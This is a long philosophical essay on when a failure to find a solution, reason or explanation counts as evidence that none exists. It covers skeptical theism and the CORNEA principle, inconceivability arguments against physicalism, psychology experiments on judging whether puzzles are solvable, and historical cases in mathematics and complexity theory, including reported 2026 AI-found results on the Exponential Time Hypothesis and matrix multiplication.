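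The compatibilist accounts that Hannah knows are not a random sample either. Most come from philosophers who had read one another, and a survey from before 1969 would have missed the accounts that followed Harry Frankfurt's argument and do not require that a person could have done otherwise. But Bergmann's reply works only against someone who generalises from a sample. If Hannah could show that every known account fails because of some feature that any account must have, she would not be relying on induction, and how she found her examples would not matter.

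### Lotteries and naps

Justin McBrayer objects that CORNEA would rule out good evidence. Suppose you hold one ticket in a fair lottery and learn that the odds of winning are one in a million. This is excellent evidence that you will lose, even though everything would look the same to you now if you were going to win. McBrayer makes the same point about his son, who almost always naps from two to four. At three o'clock, this habit is good evidence that the boy is asleep, even though the record of his past naps would be the same if he happened to be awake today.

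Like many philosophers, McBrayer interprets a statement about what would have happened "if H were false" by imagining the situation most like the actual one in which H is false, and asking whether E is still there. Wykstra and Perrine reply that such statements often describe instead what a hypothesis leads us to expect, as when a detective says that if the butler had done it, we would have found just this evidence. That is a matter of probability, and we have to assess it without assuming that we already have the evidence.

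They test this on a stricter version of the lottery. Holt buys the only ticket in a raffle at a Dutch church picnic and one of a million tickets in a Catholic raffle. His brother steals one of the two tickets, and Holt doesn't know which, so the probability that Holt's remaining ticket will lose is about .5. The brother, who always confesses truthfully, then admits to taking the Dutch ticket. Holt now has levering evidence that his remaining ticket will lose.

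If Holt's remaining ticket is a winner, either it is the Dutch ticket, which is certain to win, or it is the Catholic ticket and he is extraordinarily lucky. The first is about a million times more likely, and in that case his brother would have confessed to taking the Catholic ticket. So the probability of the actual confession, if Holt holds a winner, is about one in a million, and the evidence passes easily. The nap example is similar. Someone who doesn't yet know the boy's habits and learns that he is awake at three today would think it less likely that he naps regularly, and so less likely that the record would show regular naps.

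In *What's wrong with the counterfactual-based objection to CORNEA?*, Merlussi and Miranda argue that the reply fails if the statement about probability implies the one that McBrayer attacks. Perrine gives an example to show that it doesn't, but they argue that his example depends on a disputed theory of counterfactual conditionals. Holt's lottery seems to supply a better example. The confession is very improbable if he holds a winner. Yet of the situations in which his ticket wins, the one most like the actual situation is one where he has the Catholic ticket and his brother has said exactly the same thing.

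### The cat behind the fridge

Other critics say that CORNEA breaks a form of closure under entailment, the rule that a good reason to believe something is also a good reason to believe whatever it entails. Suppose you think there is a .5 probability that your cat is in the kitchen, and a .004 probability that she is behind the fridge, the only place in the kitchen where you couldn't see her. You look in and see no cat. The probability that she is not in the kitchen rises from .5 to .992, so you have levering evidence that she is not there. If she is not in the kitchen, she is not behind the fridge. But you can't treat what you saw as levering evidence that she is not behind the fridge, because you would have seen the same thing if she were.

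This sounds absurd, but it follows from the probabilities. After you look, the probability that she is not behind the fridge is also .992, so you can believe both claims. But it was .996 before you looked, so you already believed she wasn't there, and looking slightly lowered your confidence.

Wykstra and Perrine separate two senses of "evidence" that this objection confuses. Evidence can raise the probability of a claim, or the claim can be probable given the evidence. Only the second kind of support always extends to what the claim entails. For example, learning that the poker dealer's card is red raises the probability that it is the Jack of Hearts, but the probability that it is a jack stays at 1/13. So CORNEA does break the rule that support extends to what a claim entails, for evidence that raises probabilities, but so does probability theory, and nobody has to give up a reasonable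 belief as a result.

### Waking up after surgery

A more serious objection is that someone who reasons like Wykstra will end up unable to trust anything. If God may have reasons we cannot see for allowing a fawn to burn, God may also have such reasons for deceiving us about how old the Earth is or whether our hands exist.

In *Some Considerations Concerning CORNEA, Global Skepticism, and Trust*, Boyce works out where this charge applies. Boyce imagines that you have had a terrible accident. As the anaesthetic takes effect, you hear the surgeon say there is a fifty per cent chance of having to amputate both your hands. You wake up, look down and see them. According to CORNEA, this is levering evidence that you still have hands only if you can reasonably believe that you would have been unlikely to have such an experience without them. But if you believe in God and think that God's reasons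 are beyond you, how can you call it unlikely that God would give you a false experience? Boyce also supposes that the accident has destroyed your memory, so you can't appeal to how reliable your eyes have been.

He answers that you don't need to know God's reasons. Unless you have grounds for doubt, it is reasonable to assume that if you vividly seem to see hands, you very probably have them. Combined with the surgeon's figure of fifty per cent, this assumption implies that the experience would be very unlikely if you had no hands, as CORNEA requires. Boyce points out that most people who reject scepticism need an assumption like this about perception anyway.

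Rowe's impression that nothing justifies the fawn's suffering should not get the same default trust as the patient's, because she has no particular reason to distrust her eyes, whereas anyone who has searched for reasons or explanations knows that people often miss them. This holds even if one accepts, as some philosophers do, that whenever something seems true to a person, she has some justification for believing it unless she has a reason for doubt. Perrine accepts that this principle conflicts with CORNEA and rejects the principle, because it would justify beliefs that people formed carelessly or unreliably.

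### When ignorance spreads

Some theists go further than Wykstra and say that we have no idea how likely the world's suffering would be if God existed. Climenhaga argued in *If We Can’t Tell What Theism Predicts* (2025) that theists who hold this view should be agnostics.

Climenhaga gives an example with invented figures. Before we consider suffering, the probability that God exists is .9. The suffering we observe has a probability of .1 if there is no God. If its probability were .001 given that God exists, the probability of God's existence would fall to about .08. A theist may object that .001 is only a guess and that the true figure could be anything from 0 to 1. But then the probability that God exists could be anything from 0 to about .99. Further evidence cannot raise the bottom of that range, because each piece multiplies the odds, and zero multiplied by anything is zero. Even if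 the stars rearranged themselves to spell out the Nicene Creed, this theist could not say that God probably exists.

This argument seems to prove too much. Nobody knows how likely a certain person is to tie her left shoe first this morning if God exists, yet learning that she did so surely doesn't force anyone into agnosticism. Climenhaga replies that we know the likelihood ratio in this case is 1, because God's existence makes no difference to which shoe she ties first. His argument applies only to people who say they cannot even compare the two probabilities.

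Simek (2025), in *The Limits of Skeptical Theism*, accepts Climenhaga's argument and argues against one reply to it. A theist might stop claiming ignorance about the world's suffering as a whole, but still claim it about single cases such as the fawn. But the probability of all the evils together is the probability of the first, multiplied by the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If each of these could be anything from 0 to 1, so could the product. Simek allows an exception when we have separate information about the whole. For example, an author who believes every sentence in her book can still expect it to contain a mistake, because her earlier books did. To use this exception, a theist would have to explain why God might create a world with so much suffering, which claiming ignorance had seemed to make unnecessary.

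Climenhaga suggests that theists could draw a more modest conclusion from our ignorance. They could argue that suffering would be less unlikely if God existed than it first seems, instead of refusing to estimate how likely it would be.

### Other hard questions

Hannah can take the same advice. She doesn't know exactly how likely her search was to succeed, but if she can defend an upper limit of 20%, her probability for compatibilism should stay at .44 or higher after the search fails.

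But Hannah's reasons for setting a low limit can't be the same as Wykstra's. If God exists, we should expect some of God's reasons to be beyond us, because God would know so much more than we do. Compatibilism, by contrast, does not imply that the way to reconcile free will with determinism will be hard to find. Hannah therefore needs evidence about the problem and about people like her, such as how often philosophers have later found accounts that able predecessors overlooked. Someone who can't see how a brain could produce consciousness needs the same kind of evidence.

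Explaining away every failure also has a drawback. In *Skeptical Theism, Abductive Atheology, and Theory Versioning*, Perrine and Wykstra concede that Wykstra's defence against Rowe seems to leave theism more exposed to an argument by Paul Draper. Draper imagines two aliens watching life evolve on Earth. Both have seen that most plants do badly, and now the first animals that can feel pain appear. Natty, who thinks that no mind guides the universe, predicts that the animals will do about as badly as the plants. Theo, who believes in God, is less sure, because God might take more care of creatures that can suffer. Natty turns out to be right, and the same thing happens at later stages. Saying that God's reasons are hidden doesn't help Theo, because it doesn't improve his prediction. A compatibilist who says that the true account is beyond human understanding has a similar problem. She can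 explain why nobody has found it, but incompatibilists also expected that nobody would.

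## Can inconceivability show that a claim is false?

Many people cannot see how a brain could produce conscious experience. Brain cells pass chemical and electrical signals to one another, and it is hard to see why any amount of this should feel like something. If these people have only looked for an explanation and failed, their failure is evidence against there being one only to the extent that they were likely to find it. Some philosophers, however, think they can see that no arrangement of matter could amount to an experience, and therefore that nobody, however clever, will ever understand how one could. If they are right, physicalism, the view that physical facts fully account for conscious experience, is false.

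### The biology teacher

*The Hornswoggle Problem* (Churchland, 1996) treats much of this reasoning as a plain argument from ignorance. Churchland's high-school biology teacher was a vitalist, who thought that chemistry cannot account for life. He could not imagine how living things could come from dead bits of protein, fat and sugar, and concluded that they couldn't. Her other example is the only survivor of a plane crash, who cannot imagine how she alone lived and concludes that God must have saved her.

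According to Churchland, "I cannot imagine how" adds only "a psychological fact about the speaker", from which "nothing significant follows" about the thing itself. Aristotle could not imagine how a complex organism could come from a fertilised egg, but embryos do develop that way.

She also complains that people apply the test loosely. Some might claim that they can imagine how the brain coordinates movement but not how it produces consciousness. Nobody knows the details of either, so they can say only that sensory neurons act on interneurons, which act on motor neurons. If that is enough, they can also imagine how the brain produces consciousness by saying "The interneurons do it." People also can't easily tell in advance which problems are the deep ones. Before the twentieth century, a small irregularity in Mercury's orbit looked like a nuisance that more data would clear up, but explaining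 it required Einstein's physics. Finding out what stars consist of looked very hard, because nobody could fetch a sample, until scientists learned to identify elements from the light that the elements give off when heated.

As a general rule, "nothing significant follows" is too strong, because a psychological fact about the speaker can be evidence about something else. Similarly, the height of the mercury in a thermometer is a fact about the thermometer, but you can use it to tell how warm the room is. If a chess master looks for a checkmate in two moves and cannot see one, that is excellent evidence that there isn't one, while a beginner's failure to see one is very weak evidence.

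Churchland's more careful statements allow for this. She calls an inability to imagine a mechanism uninteresting "when not much is known" about the subject, and she grants that we would be in a different position if neuroscience had got as far with the brain as molecular biology has with heredity. Put this way, her point is about how likely we would be to find an explanation if there were one. Someone who knows little about how cells work will find life baffling whether or not chemistry explains it. The crash survivor probably saw little of how the plane broke up, so she would be just as baffled by her survival if the position of her seat had saved her.

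Her historical examples are weaker evidence than they look, because she chose cases in which people had guessed wrong. They show that such judgments can fail, but not how often.

### How habit limits what people can conceive

John Stuart Mill had made a similar complaint in the nineteenth century against William Whewell, who held that a truth is necessary if we cannot conceive of its opposite by any effort of imagination. Mill replied that what people can conceive depends on the history and habits of their minds. Someone who has always met two things together finds it harder and harder to think of them apart, until she can't. Educated people once refused to believe that anyone lived on the far side of the Earth, because they could not conceive of gravity pulling "upwards". Followers of Descartes rejected Newton's theory of gravitation because they found it inconceivable that a body could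 act where it was not.

Whewell gave Mill his best example. Chemists had established by laborious experiment that elements combine only in definite proportions. Whewell agreed that nobody could have learned this without experiments, but he also wrote that we cannot conceive of a world in which elements combine in any other way. The discoverer of the law was still alive, so Whewell had probably become unable to conceive of the alternative during his own lifetime.

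Mill thought that we can learn some things about real lines by picturing them, such as that two straight lines cannot enclose a space, because long experience has taught us that imagined lines behave like real ones. In the same way, we can learn what an unfamiliar animal looks like from a photograph, because we know from other cases that photographs are accurate. The condition that we trust imagination only where experience has shown it to be accurate is useful even for people who reject Mill's view that geometry rests on experience. Nobody can meet this condition for consciousness yet, because no one has been able to compare an imagined link between brain and experience with the real one.

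### Cutter's argument

Cutter (2023), in *The Inconceivability Argument*, thinks that in this case inconceivability is more than a habit of mind. Let Q be some truth about experience, such as that someone is having a vivid experience of pink, and let Φ be any collection of physical truths. The argument runs:

1. It is inconceivable that Q holds wholly in virtue of Φ.
2. If this is inconceivable, then Q does not hold wholly in virtue of Φ.
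3. If Q does not hold wholly in virtue of any collection of physical truths, physicalism is false.
4. So physicalism is false.

Here, "in virtue of" means that one thing consists in another, not that one causes the other. For example, a party can take place in virtue of teenagers drinking, dancing and listening to music, because those activities are part of what the party is.

"Inconceivable" also has a technical meaning. In the weakest sense, which *The Two-Dimensional Argument Against Materialism* calls negative conceivability, a claim is conceivable if nobody can rule it out by reasoning alone. A claim is positively conceivable if a person can form a coherent conception of a situation and recognise it as one in which the claim is true. She can use any concepts she has and doesn't have to picture the situation. A claim is ideally conceivable if a perfect reasoner, with all the concepts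 in the claim and no limits on memory or processing, could conceive it. Cutter's first premise combines positive and ideal conceivability, so it means that even a perfect reasoner could not form a coherent conception of physical facts adding up to an experience.

Cutter supports this by comparing cases. We can conceive of a wiggling worm that exists wholly in virtue of particles moving in certain ways. We can also conceive of a miles-long traffic jam that consists in cars slowing down after an accident and making the cars behind them slow down. Nobody can imagine every car, but a mind with more memory could. By contrast, we cannot conceive of a lump of matter that is bright pink wholly in virtue of being spherical, or of a traffic jam that exists wholly in virtue of a bearded man saying "abra kadabra". He might cause a jam by magic, but the jam could not consist in his saying the words. More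 memory would not help here, because these cases are simple and we have all the concepts we need. Cutter infers that a perfect reasoner could not conceive of them either. He finds it just as obvious that a lump could not have an experience of pink wholly in virtue of being spherical.

Cutter moves from the lump to the brain in stages. If a spherical shape cannot be conceived to constitute an experience of pink, presumably no other spatial arrangement of matter can. Letting the arrangement change over time doesn't seem to help, nor does specifying which changes cause which or adding the mathematical description that physics gives of each part. He assumes, as many philosophers do, that physics describes only structure of these kinds and how it changes. If so, no collection of physical truths can be conceived to constitute the experience.

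The second premise depends on the idea that a perfect reasoner could conceive of anything that is true. Cutter finds this plausible, but because the world might contain basic properties that no mind could grasp, he relies only on two narrower principles. One is that physical truths are conceivable. The other is that if one truth holds wholly in virtue of another, and the two are conceivable both separately and together, then it is also conceivable that the first holds wholly in virtue of the second. He knows of no plausible exception outside consciousness, and he thinks a physicalist who makes an exception for consciousness alone is guilty of special pleading.

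Even if all its premises are true, Cutter's argument does not show that the mind is separate from matter. The argument is compatible with Russellian monism, the view that matter has an inner nature that physics does not describe and that conscious experience depends partly on that nature.

### Beings without experience

The better-known conceivability argument starts from a being that people think they can conceive, one that is physically exactly like you but has no experiences. Philosophers call this being a zombie. If zombies are conceivable, the argument goes, they are possible, and if they are possible, the physical facts do not guarantee experience and physicalism is false.

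Critics usually attack the step from conceivable to possible. Saul Kripke argued that if water is H2O, it could not have been anything else, and that when we seem to conceive of water that isn't H2O, we are conceiving of some other liquid that looks and tastes like water. He thought this explanation fails for pain, because anything that feels like pain is pain. He concluded that if we can conceive of pain without a certain kind of brain activity, pain is not that activity. Wright (2018), in *Counter-Conceivability Again*, replies that conceiving is a guide to what is possible only if our concepts are adequate to the nature of what we are thinking about. Physicalists deny that our ordinary concept of pain is adequate in this way, so Kripke cannot assume it without argument.

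Cutter has doubts about this step too. We can conceive of particles arranged like a chair that do not make up any further object. Most metaphysicians think this is impossible, because they hold that such an arrangement guarantees an object. If they are right, people can conceive of impossible things, and zombies may be among them. The example does not weaken Cutter's own argument, because refuting his second premise would require a truth that no mind could conceive, and it is easy to conceive of a chair existing in virtue of its particles. He concludes that a person can reasonably accept his argument while doubting the one about zombies, but not the reverse.

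Several philosophers have parodied the zombie argument by using the same style of reasoning to argue for physicalism. They say that physicalism is conceivable, therefore possible, and therefore true. But if physicalism really is conceivable, Cutter's first premise is false. He replies that physicalism is not conceivable in the positive sense. A physicalist can understand the sentence "this experience consists in that brain activity" and find no contradiction in it, but that makes it conceivable only in the negative sense.

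### Seeing that it could not be true

Cutter argues that limited thinkers can know some facts about what a perfect reasoner could not conceive, and gives an example from the philosopher David Chalmers. Although we are not perfect reasoners, we know that no perfect reasoner could conceive that 0 = 1.

The example proves that much, but we know that 0 and 1 are different because we can see what rules out their being equal, not because we tried to conceive of it and failed. More intelligence would not remove that obstacle. Seeing that something could not be true is different from merely failing to see how it could be. Someone who merely fails has found no obstacle, and a better mind might succeed. The two can feel the same, but only the first gives a person something to show to somebody else. Hannah gives her colleague nothing to examine when she says she cannot see how a choice that the past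 had settled could be under her control. If she instead argues that nobody can do otherwise if determinism is true, and that free will requires the ability to do otherwise, he can attack either premise.

Cutter's case lies between the two. He does not derive a contradiction from the claim that experience is physical, but he doesn't just report a failure either. He argues that neither missing concepts nor limited memory can explain it. That argument is convincing for the pink lump, but there are two reasons to trust it less for the brain.

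First, we can check our judgment about the lump. Grey spheres exist, so being spherical is not enough to make something pink. Bearded men can say "abra kadabra" on an empty road. Cutter would rightly answer that we can reject the claim about the lump without looking at any grey spheres. Still, what we know about spheres confirms that our sense of the inconceivable is working in that case. Nobody has found a brain that works exactly like yours and has no experiences, so we have no such confirmation for the brain.

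The other reason is that the biology teacher could have argued in the same stages. No shape makes a lump of matter alive. Letting its parts move doesn't seem to help, and letting them push and pull one another may not seem to help either. But organisms are alive because of how their parts move and affect one another, so he would have gone wrong without noticing where.

Cutter's defenders have a good reply. Being alive consists largely in doing things, such as growing and reproducing, so once we know how the parts do them, we can conceive of a thing being alive in virtue of its parts. An experience of pink does not seem to consist in doing anything, so learning more about what the parts do seems unlikely to help. This is the best reason for treating consciousness differently from life, but some physicalists reject it. Daniel Dennett thought that how a colour looks to you is nothing more than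 all the ways you are disposed to react to it.

Dennett also doubted that people imagine what such arguments ask them to imagine. His target was Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. Nearly everyone supposes she will learn something when she first sees a colour, and Jackson concluded that the physical facts are not all the facts. Dennett replied that people imagine Mary knowing a great deal rather than everything, as if they had been told that someone owns the whole world and pictured someone very rich. In his own version, Mary's captors show her a blue banana and she notices the trick at once, because she had worked out in advance how blue would affect her. Dennett claimed only that the usual telling does not show that she would learn something, and he accused philosophers of "mistaking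 a failure of imagination for an insight into necessity".

Anyone who tries to conceive of a whole brain faces Mary's problem, because they will imagine a few cells and assume that billions more would make no difference. Cutter's stages are meant to avoid this, since they concern kinds of physical fact and not amounts. But each step from one stage to the next relies on the intuition of a limited mind. Cutter concedes that his reasoning "falls well short of conclusively establishing" the first premise, and he recommends humility about what perfect reasoners could conceive.

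### Other explanations of the failure

Whether inconceivability is evidence that a claim is false depends on what else could explain it. Steffensen (2015), in *Conceivability and the Epistemology of Modality*, argues that a person can be justified in believing something is impossible because she finds it inconceivable. He thinks philosophers have dismissed this idea too quickly, usually because her own limitations may better explain why she can't conceive of it. Traynor (2021), in *Beyond the limits of imagination*, points out that nobody concludes that a thousand-sided figure is impossible because they can't picture one. Even if everyone fails to imagine something, the failure is evidence of impossibility only if impossibility explains it better than the alternatives do.

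Traynor discusses the attempt to imagine a year in which nothing changes anywhere. If you imagine living through it, you imagine noticing time pass, and noticing is itself a change. You would fail whether or not such a year is possible, so your failure isn't evidence either way.

The philosopher Sydney Shoemaker nevertheless argued that time could pass without anything changing. He described a universe with three regions. In the first, everything freezes for a year every third year, and people in the other regions can watch this happen. The second region freezes every fourth year and the third every fifth. If the pattern continues, all three freeze together every sixtieth year, and a year passes in which nothing changes. The inhabitants would have a reason to believe in such a year even though none of them could experience it.

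Physicalists have proposed the same type of explanation for consciousness. They suggest that our concepts of experiences are so different in kind from our physical concepts that we could not combine them in the required way even if experiences were physical. Cutter allows that such an explanation may be correct but denies that it would undermine his argument. Psychology can presumably also explain why we cannot conceive of something that is red and green all over, but we are still right to take our inability to conceive of it as a reason to think that no such thing exists.

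He is right that having a psychological explanation is not enough to discredit a judgment, since every judgment has one, including the correct ones. The explanation discredits the judgment if it would lead us to expect the same failure even if the claim were true, as it would in Shoemaker's example. If the same holds for consciousness, the failure does not meet CORNEA's condition, because things would look the same to us whether or not physicalism was true. Nobody has shown whether this is so, but Cutter himself doubts that our concepts of experiences fully reveal what experiences are. If they leave something out, the missing part could be what connects an experience to the brain.

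### An answer that people could not understand

McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind–Body Problem?* (1989), draws a different conclusion from the same bafflement. He thinks that the brain does produce experience, through a natural property that fully explains it, but that humans will never be able to grasp that property. He calls a mind cognitively closed to a property if its ways of forming concepts don't allow it to grasp that property. Monkeys presumably cannot grasp the property of being an electron, but electrons still exist. On this view, consciousness depends on the brain no more miraculously than bile depends on the liver. The dependence seems miraculous because "we confuse our own cognitive limitations with objective eeriness".

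McGinn's main argument is that people have only two ways to look for the property and that neither can lead to it. They can introspect, which makes them aware of their experiences but not of how these depend on the brain. They can also observe the brain, but this teaches them about things laid out in space, and the theories they invent to explain those things will only ever need more properties of the same general sort. He puts less weight on the long record of failure, which he calls "suggestive, but scarcely conclusive".

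This is better than saying that nobody has found the answer, because it gives a reason why people would miss it. But at one point McGinn invites readers to try to conceive of an observable property of the brain that would remove the mystery, and predicts that they will fail. Churchland's objection to "I cannot imagine how" applies to this as much as to Cutter's first premise. A medieval astronomer would also have failed to conceive of an observation that would reveal what stars are made of.

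In *Against McGinn's Mysterianism*, Demircioğlu accepts that a natural solution could exist even if people could never find it, but argues that McGinn's reasons for thinking we can't find it are incompatible with its existence. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) rejects the inference from a psychological limit to a cognitive one.

If McGinn's view is correct, one of the premises of Cutter's argument may be false. Which one depends on whether only minds like ours are closed to the answer, a question McGinn leaves open. If a very different mind could understand how experience consists in physical facts, then it is not ideally inconceivable that experience does so, and Cutter's first premise is false. If experience consists in physical facts but no possible mind could understand how, the first premise is true but the second is false, because something inconceivable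 is the case. McGinn and Cutter could also both be right. McGinn insists that no spatial property of the brain could explain consciousness, so the hidden property may not be one that physics, as Cutter understands it, could describe. McGinn could then accept that physicalism in Cutter's sense is false and still maintain that experience arises from the brain without any miracle.

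## How well do people recognise an unsolvable problem?

McGinn is sure that people will never understand how the brain produces experience, but nobody can check whether he is right. Psychologists can test such judgments on a small scale by mixing solvable puzzles with unsolvable ones and seeing whether people can tell which is which.

### Puzzles without solutions

A Raven's matrix is a three-by-three grid of figures with the bottom right corner left blank. The solver works out the rules governing the rows and columns, then picks the missing figure. Lauterman and Ackerman, in *Initial judgment of solvability in non-verbal problems*, made unsolvable versions by swapping some of the figures, which broke the rules but kept the same shapes. Each participant saw thirty matrices, half of them broken, and had at most four seconds to judge whether each one had a solution. People tended to mistake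 difficulty for impossibility, calling a matrix solvable if the original was easy and unsolvable if the original was hard, whether or not it was broken.

Nobody can solve such a puzzle in four seconds, so these were only first impressions, but they lasted even when participants later had unlimited time. Participants worked longer on the matrices they had first judged solvable and were more likely to end up treating them as solvable, again regardless of whether they were. This could mislead someone like Hannah. If a problem looks hopeless to her, she will probably give up sooner, which makes her less likely to find an answer. Her failure is then weaker evidence that there is no answer, even though it seems to confirm her first impression.

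*Initial judgment of solvability (2023)* examines where these impressions come from. One of its two experiments used matrices, and the other used sets of three words, such as "pine", "crab" and "sauce", for which participants had to find a fourth word that combines with each ("apple"). The unsolvable sets were random words. The experimenters told some participants that about a third of the problems were solvable and others that about two-thirds were, although half always were. Participants' quick judgments reflected what they had been told, but also how easy the shapes were to name or how common the words were, even though the experimenters had balanced these features so that they gave no clue to whether a problem was solvable. In an earlier experiment by Sascha Topolinski and colleagues, people were more likely to think that a jumble of letters hid a word if the jumble was easy to pronounce.

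Participants were right to consider the stated share of solvable problems, because it was their only information about the prior probability. Their use of names and common words is harder to assess. It was a mistake here because of how the experiments were designed, but outside the laboratory, problems with familiar parts may be solvable more often. The experiments therefore show which cues people use, but not how often those cues mislead them in ordinary life.

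People also have a sense of how close they are to a solution. In 1987 Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe asked participants to rate every fifteen seconds how "warm" they were getting. On algebra problems the ratings climbed as participants neared the answer. The ratings rose much less before the solution on insight puzzles, which people usually solve through a sudden change in how they see the problem. Participants could also predict to some extent which algebra problems they would solve, but not which insight puzzles. Other people's average success predicted a participant's results better than the participant's own forecast did, especially on insight puzzles.

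If reconciling free will with determinism takes a new way of looking at the question, Hannah can learn little from her feeling at midnight that she is no nearer an answer. She would learn more by asking how other people have done with similar problems. But laboratory puzzles take minutes, and the only evidence about problems that take decades comes from history.

### Failures that misled

In 1835 the French philosopher Auguste Comte wrote that people would never be able to find out the chemical composition of the stars. He reasoned that we can only look at stars, and looking seemed to reveal only their shapes, distances, sizes and movements. But Joseph von Fraunhofer had already mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight. In 1859 Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen worked out that such lines show which elements are present, and astronomers soon applied the method to other stars.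 Comte was right that we can only look at stars, but he wrongly assumed that he knew everything looking could reveal.

A more recent mistake had the support of a whole field. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula's variables can be set to true or false so that all its clauses are satisfied. Each clause requires at least one of up to three variables to have a particular value. With n variables there are 2^n combinations. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced the Exponential Time Hypothesis, under which every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case, for some fixed c above zero. A better algorithm might take fewer than 2^n steps, but its worst-case running time would still grow exponentially with n.

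Nobody had proved this. Beame gives the usual grounds in his lecture notes, *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* (2024). After more than fifty years of effort, the best algorithms barely improved on brute force, so it seemed reasonable to conjecture that the problem really was that hard. The computer scientist Bill Gasarch drafted a similar list of reasons at about the same time and published it later in *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026). His first reason was that lots of people had tried and failed, which he called "not mathematical evidence" but worth noting.

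In October 2026 the AI company OpenAI published an algorithm, found by one of its models, that refutes the hypothesis. Lance Fortnow, who writes the blog Computational Complexity with Gasarch, explains the result in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). The number of steps is roughly 2 to a power that grows like n log log n/√(log n). This power grows more slowly than n, so it falls below cn for long enough formulas, however small c is. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, so humans could understand the idea even though generations of specialists had missed it.

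Those specialists were partly right. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every formula with fewer than 2^131071 variables and clauses. The observable universe has only about 2^266 atoms. So experience with real formulas could not have revealed this algorithm, and the long failure to solve large formulas quickly was no evidence against its existence. Theorists who had looked for such an algorithm on paper and found none had better evidence, but they were using the techniques they knew.

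Gasarch's list contained two other assumptions of this kind, and both were disproved in the same month. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. The obvious clever method takes about n² steps, and most experts believed that no algorithm could lower the exponent, but the new one takes about n^1.9992. Gasarch suggests that people could now conjecture that n^1.5 is the limit for 3SUM, though that could be disproved too. A fourth assumption he favoured, the Unique Games Conjecture, turned out to be true.

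Fortnow was more careful than most. In *The Moral Hazard of Avoiding Complexity Assumptions* (Computational Complexity, 2016), he wrote that researchers could not be completely confident in a stronger version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, but would probably not disprove it in the near future. That version lasted another ten years. He was predicting what researchers would manage to do, and their past failures are much better evidence for that than for what is possible.

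### Failures that were a good sign

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would stop examining proposals for trisecting an angle and for perpetual motion machines. It had received many, and none had worked. The academy was right about both, although it had no proof that trisection was impossible, and it had a mechanical argument against perpetual motion but no general law of energy.

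Pierre Wantzel published the proof about trisection in 1837. Starting from a given length, someone with a compass and an unmarked ruler can construct only lengths that she could calculate by adding, subtracting, multiplying, dividing and taking square roots. To trisect an angle of 60 degrees she would have to construct the cosine of 20 degrees, which is a solution of

8x³ − 6x − 1 = 0

No combination of those operations solves this equation. The proof covers every construction, including those nobody has tried, which two thousand years of failed attempts could not do. It rules out only a general method that uses a compass and an unmarked ruler. The Greeks already knew how to trisect any angle with a ruler that had two marks on it.

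The case against perpetual motion is different, because a law of nature rests on observation rather than proof. In the 1840s Julius Robert von Mayer, James Joule and Hermann von Helmholtz established that energy is conserved, so no machine can do work for ever without a supply of energy. Helmholtz took the impossibility of perpetual motion as a starting point, so the inventors' failures were part of the evidence for the law that later explained them. But predictions based on the law also succeeded for heat, electricity and chemistry, so physicists can be far more confident that perpetual motion is impossible than they could be from the failed machines alone.

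Experts sometimes give too little weight to failure as evidence that a goal is impossible. The schoolbook method for multiplying two n × n grids of numbers takes about n³ steps. Computer scientists began lowering the exponent in the late 1960s and had reached about 2.37 by 2025. It cannot be lower than 2. Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, recalls that his colleagues in theoretical computer science often expressed "extreme confidence" that the lowest possible exponent was 2. In November 2026 OpenAI proved that it is 9/4, or 2.25. Decades of failing to reach 2 had been a good sign that nobody could, although the failure to get below 2.37 was not a good sign that 2.37 was the limit. Aaronson had doubted his colleagues because he saw no strong argument for 2, though he had no strong argument for a higher value either.

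### P versus NP

Given a list of 300 Facebook users, you can quickly check whether they are all friends with one another. Finding such a group is much harder, and nobody knows a method significantly faster than trying all the groups. Fortnow uses this example in Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026) to introduce the P versus NP problem, which asks whether every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve. Most experts think the answer is no (P ≠ NP).

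People have found no fast algorithm for NP-complete problems, which is some evidence that P ≠ NP. They have also found no proof that such an algorithm is impossible, which is some evidence that a proof is far away. Aaronson and Fortnow both believe that P ≠ NP but disagree about how near a proof is.

In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Aaronson (2026) says he was 97% confident that P ≠ NP before the Exponential Time Hypothesis was refuted and 95% confident afterwards. His odds fell from about 32:1 to 19:1, so he treated the refutation as about 1.7 times as likely if P = NP as if P ≠ NP. A change of this size is sensible. The refutation showed that a long failure to find fast algorithms can mislead, but as Fortnow points out, the new algorithm gives nothing new for many other hard problems, and a method that worked for all of them would have to be far faster.

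Then, on 23 November 2026, OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic each proved that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that researchers had long treated as an easier first step. Aaronson raised his estimate to 96%. The proof about multiplying grids of numbers came out the next evening and included a lower limit on the exponent. Aaronson had never expected proving any limit above 2 to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. He wrote that he now felt "in my bones, for the first time ever" that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off.

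Eight days later Fortnow predicted that he would not see a proof in his lifetime, "by man or machine". He says that there are no good approaches. A proof would have to show that infinitely many efficient algorithms all fail, and nobody understands computation well enough to do that. A commenter named Patrick replied that people could once have said the same about Kepler's conjecture on the densest way to stack spheres. Mathematicians eventually proved it with techniques that did not exist in Kepler's day, even though the proof had to cover every possible arrangement. Wantzel's proof also rules out infinitely many constructions at once, so this part of Fortnow's argument is weak.

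He could make a better case from barrier results, which prove that a given technique cannot settle a question. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, mentions the best-known example, which involves oracles, imaginary devices that answer certain questions instantly. Researchers have found one oracle that would make P equal to NP if every computer had it, and another that would make them different. Many proof techniques work the same way whatever the oracle, so they cannot settle P versus NP. Unlike a record of failure, a barrier result explains why past attempts failed. But it counts against a technique, not an answer, and people can find ways around it. According to Aaronson, the proofs that VP ≠ VNP seem to avoid one famous barrier by using one of the oldest techniques in the subject.

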